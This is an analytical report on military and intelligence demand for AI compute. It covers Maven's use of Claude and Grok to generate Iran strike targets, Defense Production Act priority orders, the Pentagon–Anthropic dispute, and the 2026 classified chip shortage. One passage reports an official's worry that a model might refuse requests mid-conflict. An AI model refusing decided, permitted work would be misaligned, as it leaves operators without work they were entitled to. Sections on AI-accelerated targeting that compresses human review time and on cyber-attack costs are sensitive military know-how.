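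Most of this cost is for keeping racks ready rather than for planning. The headquarters could share racks, but in a large war all of the headquarters would probably be busy on the same day. An intelligence agency with access to the same secure systems could use the racks in quiet periods, but it would lose them during a war, when it had the most to read.

The benefit of adding copies to a single decision should fall quickly beyond a few thousand. The commander can carry out only one plan, with the ships and aircraft available. Ten times as many copies would examine 500 options instead of 50, but many of the 500 would be nearly the same. More computing might be useful for updating the plan every hour as reports arrive. It is hard to know how much better any of these plans would be, because the alternatives are never tried against a real enemy.

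#### Maven in the Iran campaign

The 2026 US and Israeli war against Iran provides the best evidence so far on military use of language models at scale. US forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System software. The system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other information into one picture of the battlefield, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists planning, target management, computer vision and generative AI among the system's basic functions.

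US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. A source who knew the system told CBS News that Claude mostly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting process. A Pentagon official said that another model, Grok, contributed to 2,000 strikes in 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*.

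Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Pentagon users consumed 20 billion tokens a day during the campaign. That is small by commercial standards: Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day, according to Epoch AI. If the Pentagon's figure includes the tokens that models read, as such figures often do, a single rack running a model the size of Kimi K3 could have handled the load if it was spread evenly through the day. If all 20 billion were output tokens, the same model would have needed 100 to 200 racks.

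The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day, which works out to 58 million tokens per strike. At AISI's price for Opus, those tokens cost about $50, and much of the use was unrelated to strikes. Even if this estimate is a hundred times too low, the tokens for each strike cost far less than most missiles.

Tech Brew reported that identifying targets took about 2,000 intelligence analysts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that AI apparently helped reduce this to about 20 people in Iran. On the task-based measure of 0.8 to 8 million tokens per analyst per working day, replacing 1,980 analysts would take 1.6 to 16 billion output tokens a day. The Pentagon's reported use is close to the top of that range, but this is only a rough check because the reported figure covers many other jobs and may count tokens differently.

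Tokens do not seem to have limited the number of strikes. According to the book *Project Maven*, cited by Kane and Chaudhry, the programme has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day, nearly 15 times the campaign's average number of daily strikes. Stanley said the war had shown that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations over 90 days around its stock of munitions. Once a system can find targets faster than aircraft can strike them, running more copies of it cannot increase the number of strikes.

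But they can make human review harder. If 20 people worked around the clock to check all 1,000 of the first day's targets, they would have about half an hour for each. At 5,000 targets a day, they would have less than six minutes. A military that wanted to keep the half hour would need 100 reviewers, or would have to use its extra computing to check targets more carefully instead of finding more. The Arms Control Association reports that critics blamed excessive reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths in Iran. The White House maintained that every target was legitimate.

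The Pentagon may have wanted more than the 20 billion tokens it used. DefenseScoop describes compute as a major bottleneck in spreading AI through the armed forces, and officials say that chips approved for classified work are especially hard to get. Demand was also growing, with Maven users rising from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Yet Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, found in June that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI.

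The war also showed how much harm an interruption could do. Ma reports that after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the terms for using Claude, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, recalled asking himself what would happen if the software failed or refused a request in the next such fight. A staff that has replaced most of its analysts with AI cannot bring them back quickly, so the copies of the model it needs at that moment matter far more than its average use suggests.

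### Where compute binds most tightly

The ranking below starts with the work that compute limits most. The rack figures would change if the invented workloads above changed, but the order should be more reliable because it depends mainly on what else each kind of work has to wait for.

| Work | Approximate cost of one task | Computing for a large programme | What else sets a limit | How tightly compute binds |
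|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Less than a hundredth of a cent to screen a message, about one cent to study it | 134–188 racks with a strict filter, 11,600 without one | False alarms and the time of the people who use the findings | Tightly, at all times |
| Planning | $63,000 for six hours with 5,000 copies | 23 racks for each headquarters, 230 for ten | Forces, munitions and the commander's time | Tightly in a crisis, loosely otherwise |
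| Design | Up to $300 per engineer per day | 60–500 racks for 10,000 engineers | Simulation, testing and manufacture | Moderately at first, then hardly at all |
| Cyber | $168 for an undefended simulated network | 4 racks to attack 100,000 networks in a year, about 290 to guard them | Worthwhile targets, access, detection and human approval | Loosely for attack, more tightly for defence |

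## Competing civilian demand and the state's power to override it

Most of the server racks that a military could use for intelligence or planning belong to companies with other customers. How much capacity the military can get depends on how much those customers will pay and how far the law lets the government take priority over them.

### Who else wants the chips

AI developers divide their chips between serving customers and improving their models. If OpenAI still used 44 percent of its computing power to run models at the end of 2025, nearly a million of its 1.74 million H100 equivalents were used for research and training.

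Customers want more of the available compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $9 billion at the start of the year. OpenAI's president testified that the company planned to triple its compute spending to $50 billion in 2026.

Cloud customers and the owners' other businesses, such as the advertising systems at Google and Meta, use most of the rest. The customers include smaller AI developers, companies that run open models, and users of AI for video, biology and robotics.

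Losing chips would affect these users differently. A company whose customer service runs on a model would notice within minutes, a research team would lose days or weeks of work, and an advertising system would earn somewhat less. For now a government could start with the least harmful cuts, but that may change. Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five. Almost any large military claim would then take compute from leading developers.

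### Demand against supply

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the growth of token demand with the growth of capacity. Google's models were processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and one outside estimate put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures had been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold.

These rates give a rough date for a shortage:

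**years until demand catches up = ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(demand growth ÷ supply growth)**

Epoch AI estimated potential demand from software engineers. Nearly half of the world's roughly 30 million engineers used AI daily in 2025. If all these daily users consumed as much as Meta's employees or Apple's heaviest users, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 could supply 6 billion output tokens a second. Demand would catch up with supply in four or five months on the high estimate and in about three years on the low one. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, supply falls to 500 million a second. The high estimate of demand is already eight times that, and the low one would pass it in ten months.

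Epoch AI concludes that a compute crunch is probably near, especially for long inputs. But the range of dates is wide, and the demand figures count tokens from models of unknown size, many of them probably small. If capacity for agent work keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, as Li later measured over one year, the three years would become more than four.

Some rationing has already begun. Anthropic has cut customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. Chip rental prices rose 30 percent in early 2026, so a fixed budget could rent nearly a quarter less. Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

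A defence ministry can outbid most companies, so this kind of shortage would mainly raise its costs. Peak-hour limits are harder to deal with because, although a ministry can run its archive searches at night, it can't choose when it will have to respond to an attack.

### Five ways to get a share

A government can use money, contracts, construction or compulsion. The table lists the American options in order of force:

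| Method | Legal basis | Time needed | Cost | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at the market price | Ordinary procurement law | Days to weeks, if chips are free | About $22,000 per H100e per year at $2.50 an hour | The lowest bidders |
| Reserve by contract | Procurement contract or voluntary agreement | Hours to days, once the contract exists | A retainer, plus the price of any use | Customers who accepted interruptible service |
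| Build | Congressional funding, or a lease of military land | About two years | About $32,000 per H100e in capital, judging by Microsoft's Georgia site | Other buyers of new chips and power |
| Place a priority order | Defense Production Act, Title I | Two or three weeks for an answer, then delivery | The price of a comparable ordinary order | Customers without priority |
| Requisition | Doubtful without a new law | Days to issue an order, longer to run the site | Compensation to the owner | Everyone using the site |

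The market price depends on how quickly the buyer needs the chips. If Anthropic's $15 billion a year deal with SpaceXAI covered only the 300,000 H100e of Colossus 1, the rate would be $5.70 per H100e per hour. The true rate is lower because the deal also includes part of Colossus 2, though Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. At $5.70, a billion dollars a year would rent about 110 racks instead of 250.

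Reserving chips would cost less than renting them all year. US airlines already have such an arrangement with the military. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, they promise planes for emergencies and receive peacetime military business in return. If cloud companies accepted a retainer of a fifth of the rental price, the Pentagon could reserve a million H100e for about $4.4 billion a year. The companies would sell the same capacity to customers who agreed to interruptions. The main risk is that those customers might include hospitals or weapons manufacturers, which the government would be reluctant to cut off in a war.

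Building new data centers takes no existing chips away from civilian users, but it is too slow for a crisis that has already begun. The Army has offered companies land on its bases, and the Pentagon has a data-center programme of its own. *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that the Army's call for ideas drew 200 proposals from industry, for manufacturing upgrades and other projects as well as data centers. Federal law lets the armed forces lease out land they don't currently need and accept payment in money or in kind, so a developer could pay part of its rent in computing. Without such a term in the lease, being the landlord would give the Army no special claim on a commercial data center's chips.

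### Priority orders

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I lets the president require private companies to perform defence contracts before any others. It also lets the president direct how companies distribute "materials, services, and facilities", a power called allocation.

The Defense Production Act's wording is broad enough to cover rented computing. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government regularly uses priority orders for defence procurement, including software and IT services. A priority order for AI would put the government ahead of other customers for a product they already buy, a power Rozenshtein considers well established.

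The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the scheme, describes the procedure in its guide *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024). Suppose the Pentagon wants 500 racks from a cloud company for an approved programme. Its order must carry a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a certification statement. The company has 15 working days to accept or reject the order in writing, or 10 if the order has the higher of two ratings. If the company can't meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can meet. It can't make acceptance conditional on obtaining more chips.

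The company would then have to fill the Pentagon's order before unrated ones, and the rules give it some protection if the customers it delays claim damages. It could pass the priority on to its American suppliers, for example to get servers sooner. But the rules apply only inside the United States. They cover a foreign company's data center in Texas but not an American company's data center in the Emirates, and the Pentagon can't use them to move an order forward at a chip factory in Taiwan.

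If the Pentagon had priority access to computing hardware, it could run an open model without anything further, but to run a closed model it would also need the developer's consent or a stronger legal claim than priority.

#### The threat against Anthropic

That stronger claim was at issue in February 2026. Anthropic's Pentagon contract barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted those limits removed and threatened to invoke the Act if the company did not agree by that Friday, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Lawfare reported that by then the administration had apparently dropped this threat and turned to designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, with a six-month transition during which Claude would remain available.

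The legal question was whether Claude without its usage limits would be the same product on different terms or a product that Anthropic doesn't sell. Companies may normally reject an order for a service they don't perform. Rozenshtein thinks that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, but that forcing Anthropic to retrain the model would be much harder to defend.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about which uses the company would permit, and nobody accused it of supplying too few tokens. The Biden administration had earlier used a different part of the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests. The government is not publicly known to have used a priority order to take AI chips from commercial customers.

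#### An expiring law

Most of the Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and the stopgap measure printed in the Congressional Record (2026) extended it only to December 11. Unless Congress acts again, the power to place new priority orders will lapse then. The authority for voluntary agreements with industry is among the few provisions that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). An airline-style reserve of chips might therefore have a more lasting legal basis than a priority order.

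A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would limit Title I priorities to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Because the president declares national emergencies, this limit may do little more than require the president to sign a declaration first. It would at least prevent an administration from taking chips quietly under a routine procurement programme.

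### Allocation and requisition

The allocation power would let the government go further, for example by ordering every cloud company to set aside a tenth of its capacity. During the Korean War, the government used this power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. It has rarely used the power since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the pandemic, so courts have had little chance to define the power's limits.

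Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the government must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence. It must also find that meeting defence needs any other way would cause serious disruption and hardship. A compute shortage would make both findings easier to defend, but lawyers could still argue over whether rented computing counts as a material.

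The Act's separate power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who took over a data center today would probably face the same objection, and the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owner.

Seizure would also be an inefficient way to get tokens, because the government might lose the staff who keep the racks productive. An order that left the company in charge but required it to serve the government would yield more tokens. The possibility of requisition may have more effect than requisition itself, because a company that fears losing control of a site has a reason to accept a contract first.

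### Moving 1, 10 or 50 percent

Suppose the United States had 10 million H100e in operation, within the range for the end of 2025. About 40 percent of that is in Blackwell racks, which run large models far better than older chips do. If the military takes Blackwell racks first, the estimates from earlier sections give:

| Share moved | Blackwell racks | Worker-equivalents, Kimi K2.6 with long inputs | Worker-equivalents, a model the size of Kimi K3 |
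|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 560 | 60,000–600,000 | 7,000–140,000 |
| 10 percent | 5,600 | 0.6–6 million | 70,000–1.4 million |
| 50 percent | 22,000, plus a million H100e of older chips | 2.4–24 million | 0.3–5.6 million |

Five times as many chips give only four times as many workers in the last step, because the Blackwell racks run out.

Most of the hypothetical programmes in the last section would need only a small share of the national stock of racks. Reading intercepts with a strict filter, keeping ten headquarters ready, supporting 10,000 weapons engineers, and attacking and guarding 100,000 networks would together take between 430 and 1,210 racks, or 1 to 2 percent of the stock. Studying all 10 billion intercepted messages a day would take 11,600 racks, or about a fifth.

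How much everyone else loses depends on who gives up the chips. At $2.50 an hour, the three shares would rent for $2.2 billion, $22 billion and $110 billion a year, although buying on the larger scales would raise the price. For comparison, the Pentagon requested about $30 billion for Defense Production Act programmes in fiscal year 2027.

Lost sales could exceed the rent on the chips. If Anthropic earned $30 billion a year from 1.3 million H100e and used half of them to serve customers, each of those brought in about $46,000 a year. At that rate, if the state took 1 percent of the national stock, all of it from chips serving customers, companies would lose about $4.6 billion in annual revenue. If it took 10 percent, they would lose about $46 billion.

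Developers might protect their customers and cut research instead. The time they would need to regain the lost computing depends on how fast their stock grows:

**delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − share of research compute lost)) ÷ ln(yearly growth)**

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. At that rate, a developer that loses the same share of its chips as everyone else would face these delays:

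| Share of chips lost | Delay if research and customers lose equally | Delay if research bears the whole loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 3 days | 5 days |
| 10 percent | 4 weeks | 2 months |
| 50 percent | 6 months | Research stops |

The last column assumes that the developer uses half its chips for research. The real delays could be shorter, since researchers can look for methods that need less computing. But they could be much longer if the government took the one site where a developer was training its next model, because large training runs need many closely linked chips. A military that insisted on the newest racks would also set developers back more than the table shows, because 10 percent of the national stock is equivalent to a quarter of the country's Blackwell racks.

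A patient government could avoid most of this disruption by claiming new chips before anyone else starts using them. If the stock of chips triples every year, it grows by 10 percent in about a month and by 50 percent in about four and a half months. A month's delay may matter a great deal in wartime, but in peacetime the general supply of chips would probably not hold a determined American military back for long, provided it could run its secret work on them.

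### How Britain rationed the Bombes

Once the armed forces have their share of compute, they still have to divide it among themselves. In the Second World War, the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park used electromechanical machines called Bombes to search for the daily settings of the German Enigma cipher. A group called Hut 8 attacked naval messages, while Hut 6 attacked those of the German army and air force. Both needed time on the same Bombes, so they had to agree on whose jobs ran first.

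On February 1, 1942, the Atlantic U-boats began using an Enigma with a fourth wheel, which multiplied the number of settings to search by at least 26. Over the following weeks the codebreakers found the settings for only three days of U-boat messages. According to histories of Bletchley Park, each day's settings took six Bombes 17 days to find, or 102 days of machine time, so the messages were weeks old before anybody could read them. The same machines could solve many army and air force keys in that time. The U-boat messages stayed unread for most of 1942, even though Britain was losing ships it could hardly spare.

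The blackout ended in December because sailors had recovered a weather codebook from a sinking U-boat, not because the codebreakers had more machine time. The codebook let them solve the settings with the Bombes they already had. Faster four-wheel machines followed in 1943. The US Navy built more than a hundred, and when naval work was slack it ran army and air force keys on them for the British.

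The date the Allies found a method for breaking the U-boat key mattered more than how they allocated the Bombes, because no reasonable share of the machines could have made up for the missing method. Once the method existed, the number of machines determined how many keys the Allies could read and how soon. The Bombes also needed operators. In October 1941, four senior codebreakers wrote directly to Winston Churchill about staff shortages that were delaying their work.

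Britain had an easier problem than a modern government in one respect, since the Bombes belonged to the state and had no paying customers.

### Limits on new supply

Claiming new chips helps a state only if companies can build data centers to house them. In July 2026 New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers to keep residents from paying for power lines to serve projects that might never be built. Sofi (2026) argues in *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* that the question of who bears this risk now limits construction, in addition to the shortage of equipment.

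The largest conflict is in PJM, the electricity market that covers 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. Developers there plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centers, equal to about 30 percent of the region's peak demand in summer 2025. These data centers would hold around 45 million H100e if they were filled with GB200 racks, allowing for cooling. That is more than the world is likely to have running at the end of 2026. Developers won't build all the planned capacity, because some submit the same project to several utilities.

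Planned data centers can raise electricity costs before they start running. The grid operator PJM buys generating capacity up to three years ahead, based on forecasts of demand. Its independent monitor calculated that removing data centers from the forecast would have cut the bill in one auction by $6.5 billion, or 40 percent. Data centers that were not yet running accounted for almost all of that amount. The monitor warned that price limits distorted the result.

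The same region has half of America's aluminium capacity and 31 percent of its steel capacity. In a war, weapons factories would need more electricity at the same time as the military wanted more tokens. A government that gave data centers first claim on power could slow production of the munitions required by the plans its software helped make.

Washington has mostly tried to increase supply. The White House's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, addressed federal permits, but states and towns control many other permits. In April 2026 President Trump issued determinations under Title III of the Defense Production Act, which provides money for production. In one he found that the grid and its supply chains were essential to national defence, and in another that financial risk and slow regulation were holding back large energy projects.

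These determinations let the government buy, commit to buy and subsidise, but they don't override a state moratorium or settle who pays for a power line. The first results have also been political. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the latest payment went to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries.

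The government has also begun to prepare compulsory measures for energy. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule that took effect on December 4, 2026, lets the department issue priority and allocation orders for energy, as the Department of Energy already could. Such orders could in principle speed up a data center's power supply, but they depend on the same expiring law.

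In a blackout, data centers may be among the first users to leave the grid. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that an October order allowed a power distributor to move large customers onto their back-up supplies. A military that rents commercial chips would need to know how long those supplies last.

### The Mississippi lawsuit

The government has extended the national-security argument to a Mississippi lawsuit over a data center's power supply. In April 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that develops the Grok model. It alleged that xAI was running dozens of gas turbines near homes and schools, without the permit required by the Clean Air Act, to power a $20 billion data center.

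In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the data center was critical to the economy and the military and that Mississippi had decided no permit was necessary, according to *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026). The department also said that enforcing federal law was ultimately the government's job, not that of private groups.

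Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven, which includes Grok, processed nearly two billion tokens a day on the department's top-secret network (Terrill, 2026, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*).

That volume is too small to justify the power plant by itself. If the figure counts tokens read as well as written, one rack running a model the size of Kimi K3 could process it in less than an hour. If every token were output, it would take 10 to 20 racks. xAI's two Memphis-area data centers had the computing power of about 3,000 racks at the end of 2025, and xAI has since rented one of the data centers to Anthropic.

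Stanley's stronger argument was that closing the plant would reduce xAI's capacity to train better versions of Grok, and that the Pentagon would fall behind its adversaries. That argument depends on when the next model arrives and hardly at all on how many tokens the military uses now.

In October a federal judge rejected the Trump administration's request to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI (*Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). By November 1 the judge had also denied xAI's motion to dismiss, and the case is going ahead (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026).

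## The 2026 chip shortage in US classified computing

An intelligence agency can buy chips or order them ahead of other customers, but it can use them for classified work only in a building approved for it. In 2026 American companies had the equivalent of millions of H100 chips running in commercial data centers, but US spy agencies still could not run some of the newest models. This shortage is the best real-world test so far of the allocation claim, because the country already had both the models and the chips.

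The New York Times reported the shortage in May 2026, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA), and other agencies run their secret AI work on classified clouds, mostly Amazon's. According to current and former officials, these clouds lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200. The newest versions of ChatGPT required those chips, so the agencies could not test or use these versions on classified networks.

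The officials spoke anonymously, and the White House declined to discuss the shortage. A spokesman complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but did not deny any specific claim.

### A few racks would have been enough to start

Testing a model takes little hardware. Microsoft's Georgia site cost about $32,000 per H100e, including the building, or $5.8 million per GB200 rack. Ten racks would cost $58 million, a small sum for the CIA, and could run around 2,000 agent sessions at once with a model the size of Kimi K3. The shortage probably arose because no approved building had suitable racks ready, not because the agencies needed an enormous amount of computing.

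The case therefore only partly fits the allocation claim, which predicts that early users of a model will have too few copies. The CIA had no copies of the newest ChatGPT on its classified networks, and for analysts using those networks, the effect was the same as if OpenAI had released the model months later.

OpenAI has not published the size of its models, so outsiders can only infer why they need these particular chips. Memory is probably one reason. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, while the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3 take up 1,400 gigabytes at half a byte each. One copy of the weights would have to be split across at least three servers, and data moves much more slowly between servers than inside a rack. Software may be another reason, since a company has little incentive to adapt its newest model to older machines for a few agencies.

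Anthropic's Mythos also runs on the previous generation of chips, though less efficiently. To get around the shortage, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles authorised the NSA to keep using an Anthropic model, even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The shortage may have strengthened Anthropic's position in negotiations. The NSA contract that the two sides were finalising in May left out the phrase "any lawful use", which the Pentagon had insisted on, and barred the agency from using the model on Americans' data. But officials said they accepted these terms because the law already restricts what the NSA and CIA may collect on Americans.

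### Why commercial chips could not fill the gap

Secret work needs several things at once, and the scarcest one sets the limit:

**usable racks = the smallest of (racks bought, racks that approved buildings can power and cool, racks with security clearance, racks covered by a contract for the model)**

For example, an agency might buy 100 racks, but its approved buildings can power and cool only 20, and security officials have cleared only 5. The agency could use only those 5, and buying more would not help.

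The new chips are harder to power and cool. A GB200 rack draws up to about 130 kilowatts, as much as 13 eight-chip H100 servers. Fans cannot remove that much heat from a single rack, so the building needs liquid cooling as well as a larger electricity supply. A hall that works for older servers may have neither.

The building's computers also have to be physically separate from ordinary networks. Intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), sealed rooms that meet strict rules on construction, access and equipment. The networks in these rooms never connect to the public internet.

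Operators manage commercial data centers remotely, many customers share them, and most of their staff have no security clearance. To convert one for classified work, a company would have to move other customers out, cut the outside connections, bring in cleared staff and rebuild the rooms. Security officials would then have to inspect and approve the result. Congress has tried to speed up approvals. The FY2026 defense authorization act requires deadlines for the Pentagon officials who authorize cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

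Separating classified from commercial computing also makes each chip less useful. If secret work needs 100 racks on an ordinary day and 400 in a crisis, a classified cloud has to keep 400. A commercial operator could rent out the other 300 until the crisis came, but a classified cloud can use them only for other secret work.

Nobody had prepared suitable buildings because the agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years, and new models turned out to need more computing than many experts had expected. The budget schedule made this worse, because federal agencies usually start planning a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. To have money in October 2025, they would have had to plan for the new racks in spring 2024, just after Nvidia announced them.

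The Pentagon had bought some chips of its own, but without much of a plan. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes "fragmented, disconnected" clusters that offices had acquired piecemeal.

Agencies could put some questions to models on unclassified networks, which use ordinary commercial data centers. Former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets. Even with no classified documents attached, a question about flaws in one make of radar, for example, reveals the agency's interest in that radar.

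### The money requested

The government responded with one quick transfer of funds and several much larger funding requests. The table shows how many racks each sum would buy at the Georgia site's price. The actual numbers would be lower, because secure buildings spread over several places would cost more per rack.

| Response | Sum | GB200 racks at the commercial price | Status in early December 2026 |
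|---|---|---|---|
| Money moved from other programmes for spy agencies | $800 million | about 140 | Transfer under way in May, results not public |
| Secret request for spy agencies | $9 billion | about 1,500 | Approved by the White House, decision by Congress not public |
| AI Arsenal, the Pentagon's own data centers | $29.5 billion | about 5,100 | Not funded |
| Whole sovereign-AI plan, including AI Arsenal | $46 billion | about 7,900 | Not funded |

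The $800 million would pay for about as many racks as the hypothetical agency in an earlier section needed to screen 10 billion messages a day with a strict filter. The $9 billion would pay for about 1 percent of the computing power likely to be running in the United States at the end of 2026, but it is a very large request for the agencies. It equals 11 percent of the $81.9 billion that the administration requested for national intelligence in fiscal 2027, a figure given in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

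#### AI Arsenal

The Pentagon has an even larger plan, called AI Arsenal. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes it as a programme to build SCIF-accredited data centers at several sites and fill them with the first government-owned fleet of the latest chips.

Epoch AI's figures for the Georgia site imply a price of about $28 billion per gigawatt, so AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion would pay for a little over one gigawatt of commercial data center. A data center that size would hold about 920,000 H100e, nearly as much computing power as Meta's AI laboratory was using at the end of 2025. If secure construction doubled the price, the money would still pay for about 2,500 racks, more than the 430 to 1,210 that the hypothetical military programmes considered earlier needed in total, as long as the intelligence agency filtered its intercepts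 strictly.

The wider sovereign-AI plan would also pay for computing at regional military headquarters, computing capacity owned and run by contractors, and small containerized data centers that troops could take into the field.

#### Amazon and CoreWeave

Private companies are building too. In 2025 Amazon announced a $50 billion expansion of its cloud for government customers, though that cloud also serves unclassified work. In June, Konkel (2026) reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* that Amazon was opening a secret cloud for contractors and offering intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits. The credits lower the price of computing for agencies that can already get it, but do not put liquid-cooled racks in buildings that have none.

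On July 30 the chip-rental company CoreWeave announced that it would run its platform inside SCIFs, with the defence contractor Leidos handling accreditation and secure design. Constantin (2026) wrote in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the constraint was "not chips but clearance".

This account and the Times's can both be true. CoreWeave has many chips and needs approved rooms to put them in, while the CIA has approved rooms but lacked the right chips inside them. Nationally, the shortage was of accredited space with enough power and cooling. That supports the view that allocation matters, but a military could not have solved the problem just by claiming a larger share of the nation's chips.

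Even with funding, the agencies would have to wait for the buildings. If a classified site took the same 24 months as a large commercial one, agencies that received funding in December 2026 would have working racks around the end of 2028. Upgrading a hall already approved for classified work should be quicker. Nvidia usually releases a new chip every year, so a plan that specifies today's racks could deliver hardware two generations old.

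### What Congress has decided

The administration placed the whole $46 billion in a $350 billion defence package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* found that the line for buying equipment had no ordinary funding and had received no money in the two previous years. If the package failed, there would be no smaller existing programme to continue.

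Support in Congress was weak. Federal Budget IQ reported that neither chamber's armed services committee took up the package in its annual defence policy bill. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1.1 trillion in ordinary defence spending by 34 votes to 27, according to MeriTalk, while the dispute over the other $350 billion continued. Lackey (2026) noted in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that by July leading Republicans on the spending committees had also become less enthusiastic about the package.

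In November the Senate Appropriations Committee tried to rescue part of the package. According to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, its bill moves nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into ordinary spending. The bill includes $40.6 billion for new multi-year munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters. If all three came from the package, about $13 billion would remain for everything else the committee moved, so the bill could fund at most that much of the $46 billion computing plan.

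Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defence spending subcommittee, said in November that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Democrats won the midterm elections and expect to take over the House on January 3, after which Republicans could no longer pass a reconciliation package alone.

The government is running on a stopgap funding law that expires on December 11. Such laws normally continue existing programmes at the previous year's level and do not start new ones. The White House has asked for exceptions for Golden Dome and a new battleship, and AI Arsenal would also need one.

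On December 3 Senate leaders were preparing a bill that would combine another stopgap funding measure with the annual defence policy bill. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that negotiators had not settled the full-year defence budget. It cited one budget expert who saw "zero" chance that Congress would approve even the ordinary part of the Pentagon's request in full.

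The $9 billion for spy agencies is harder to track. ExecutiveGov reported that the House intelligence bill, which the committee passed on July 20, would significantly increase funding for access to frontier models. Such a bill only authorises spending, and Congress must also appropriate the money before agencies can use it. The Senate committee put its amounts in a classified annex. None of the eleven AI sections in the public summary of its bill deals with buying chips; they cover matters such as targeting, security research and exports.

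### Delays that chips did not cause

Other US agencies also went without frontier models or lost them in 2026. To judge whether the chip shortage was the cause, it is useful to ask whether each problem would have gone away if every classified data center had had plenty of Grace Blackwell racks.

With enough chips, the CIA could probably have used the newest ChatGPT. The NSA needed a separate agreement as well as the chips, because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover it. The NSA was still seeking more access in late August, when its deputy director said it wanted "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

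#### The NSA and Mythos

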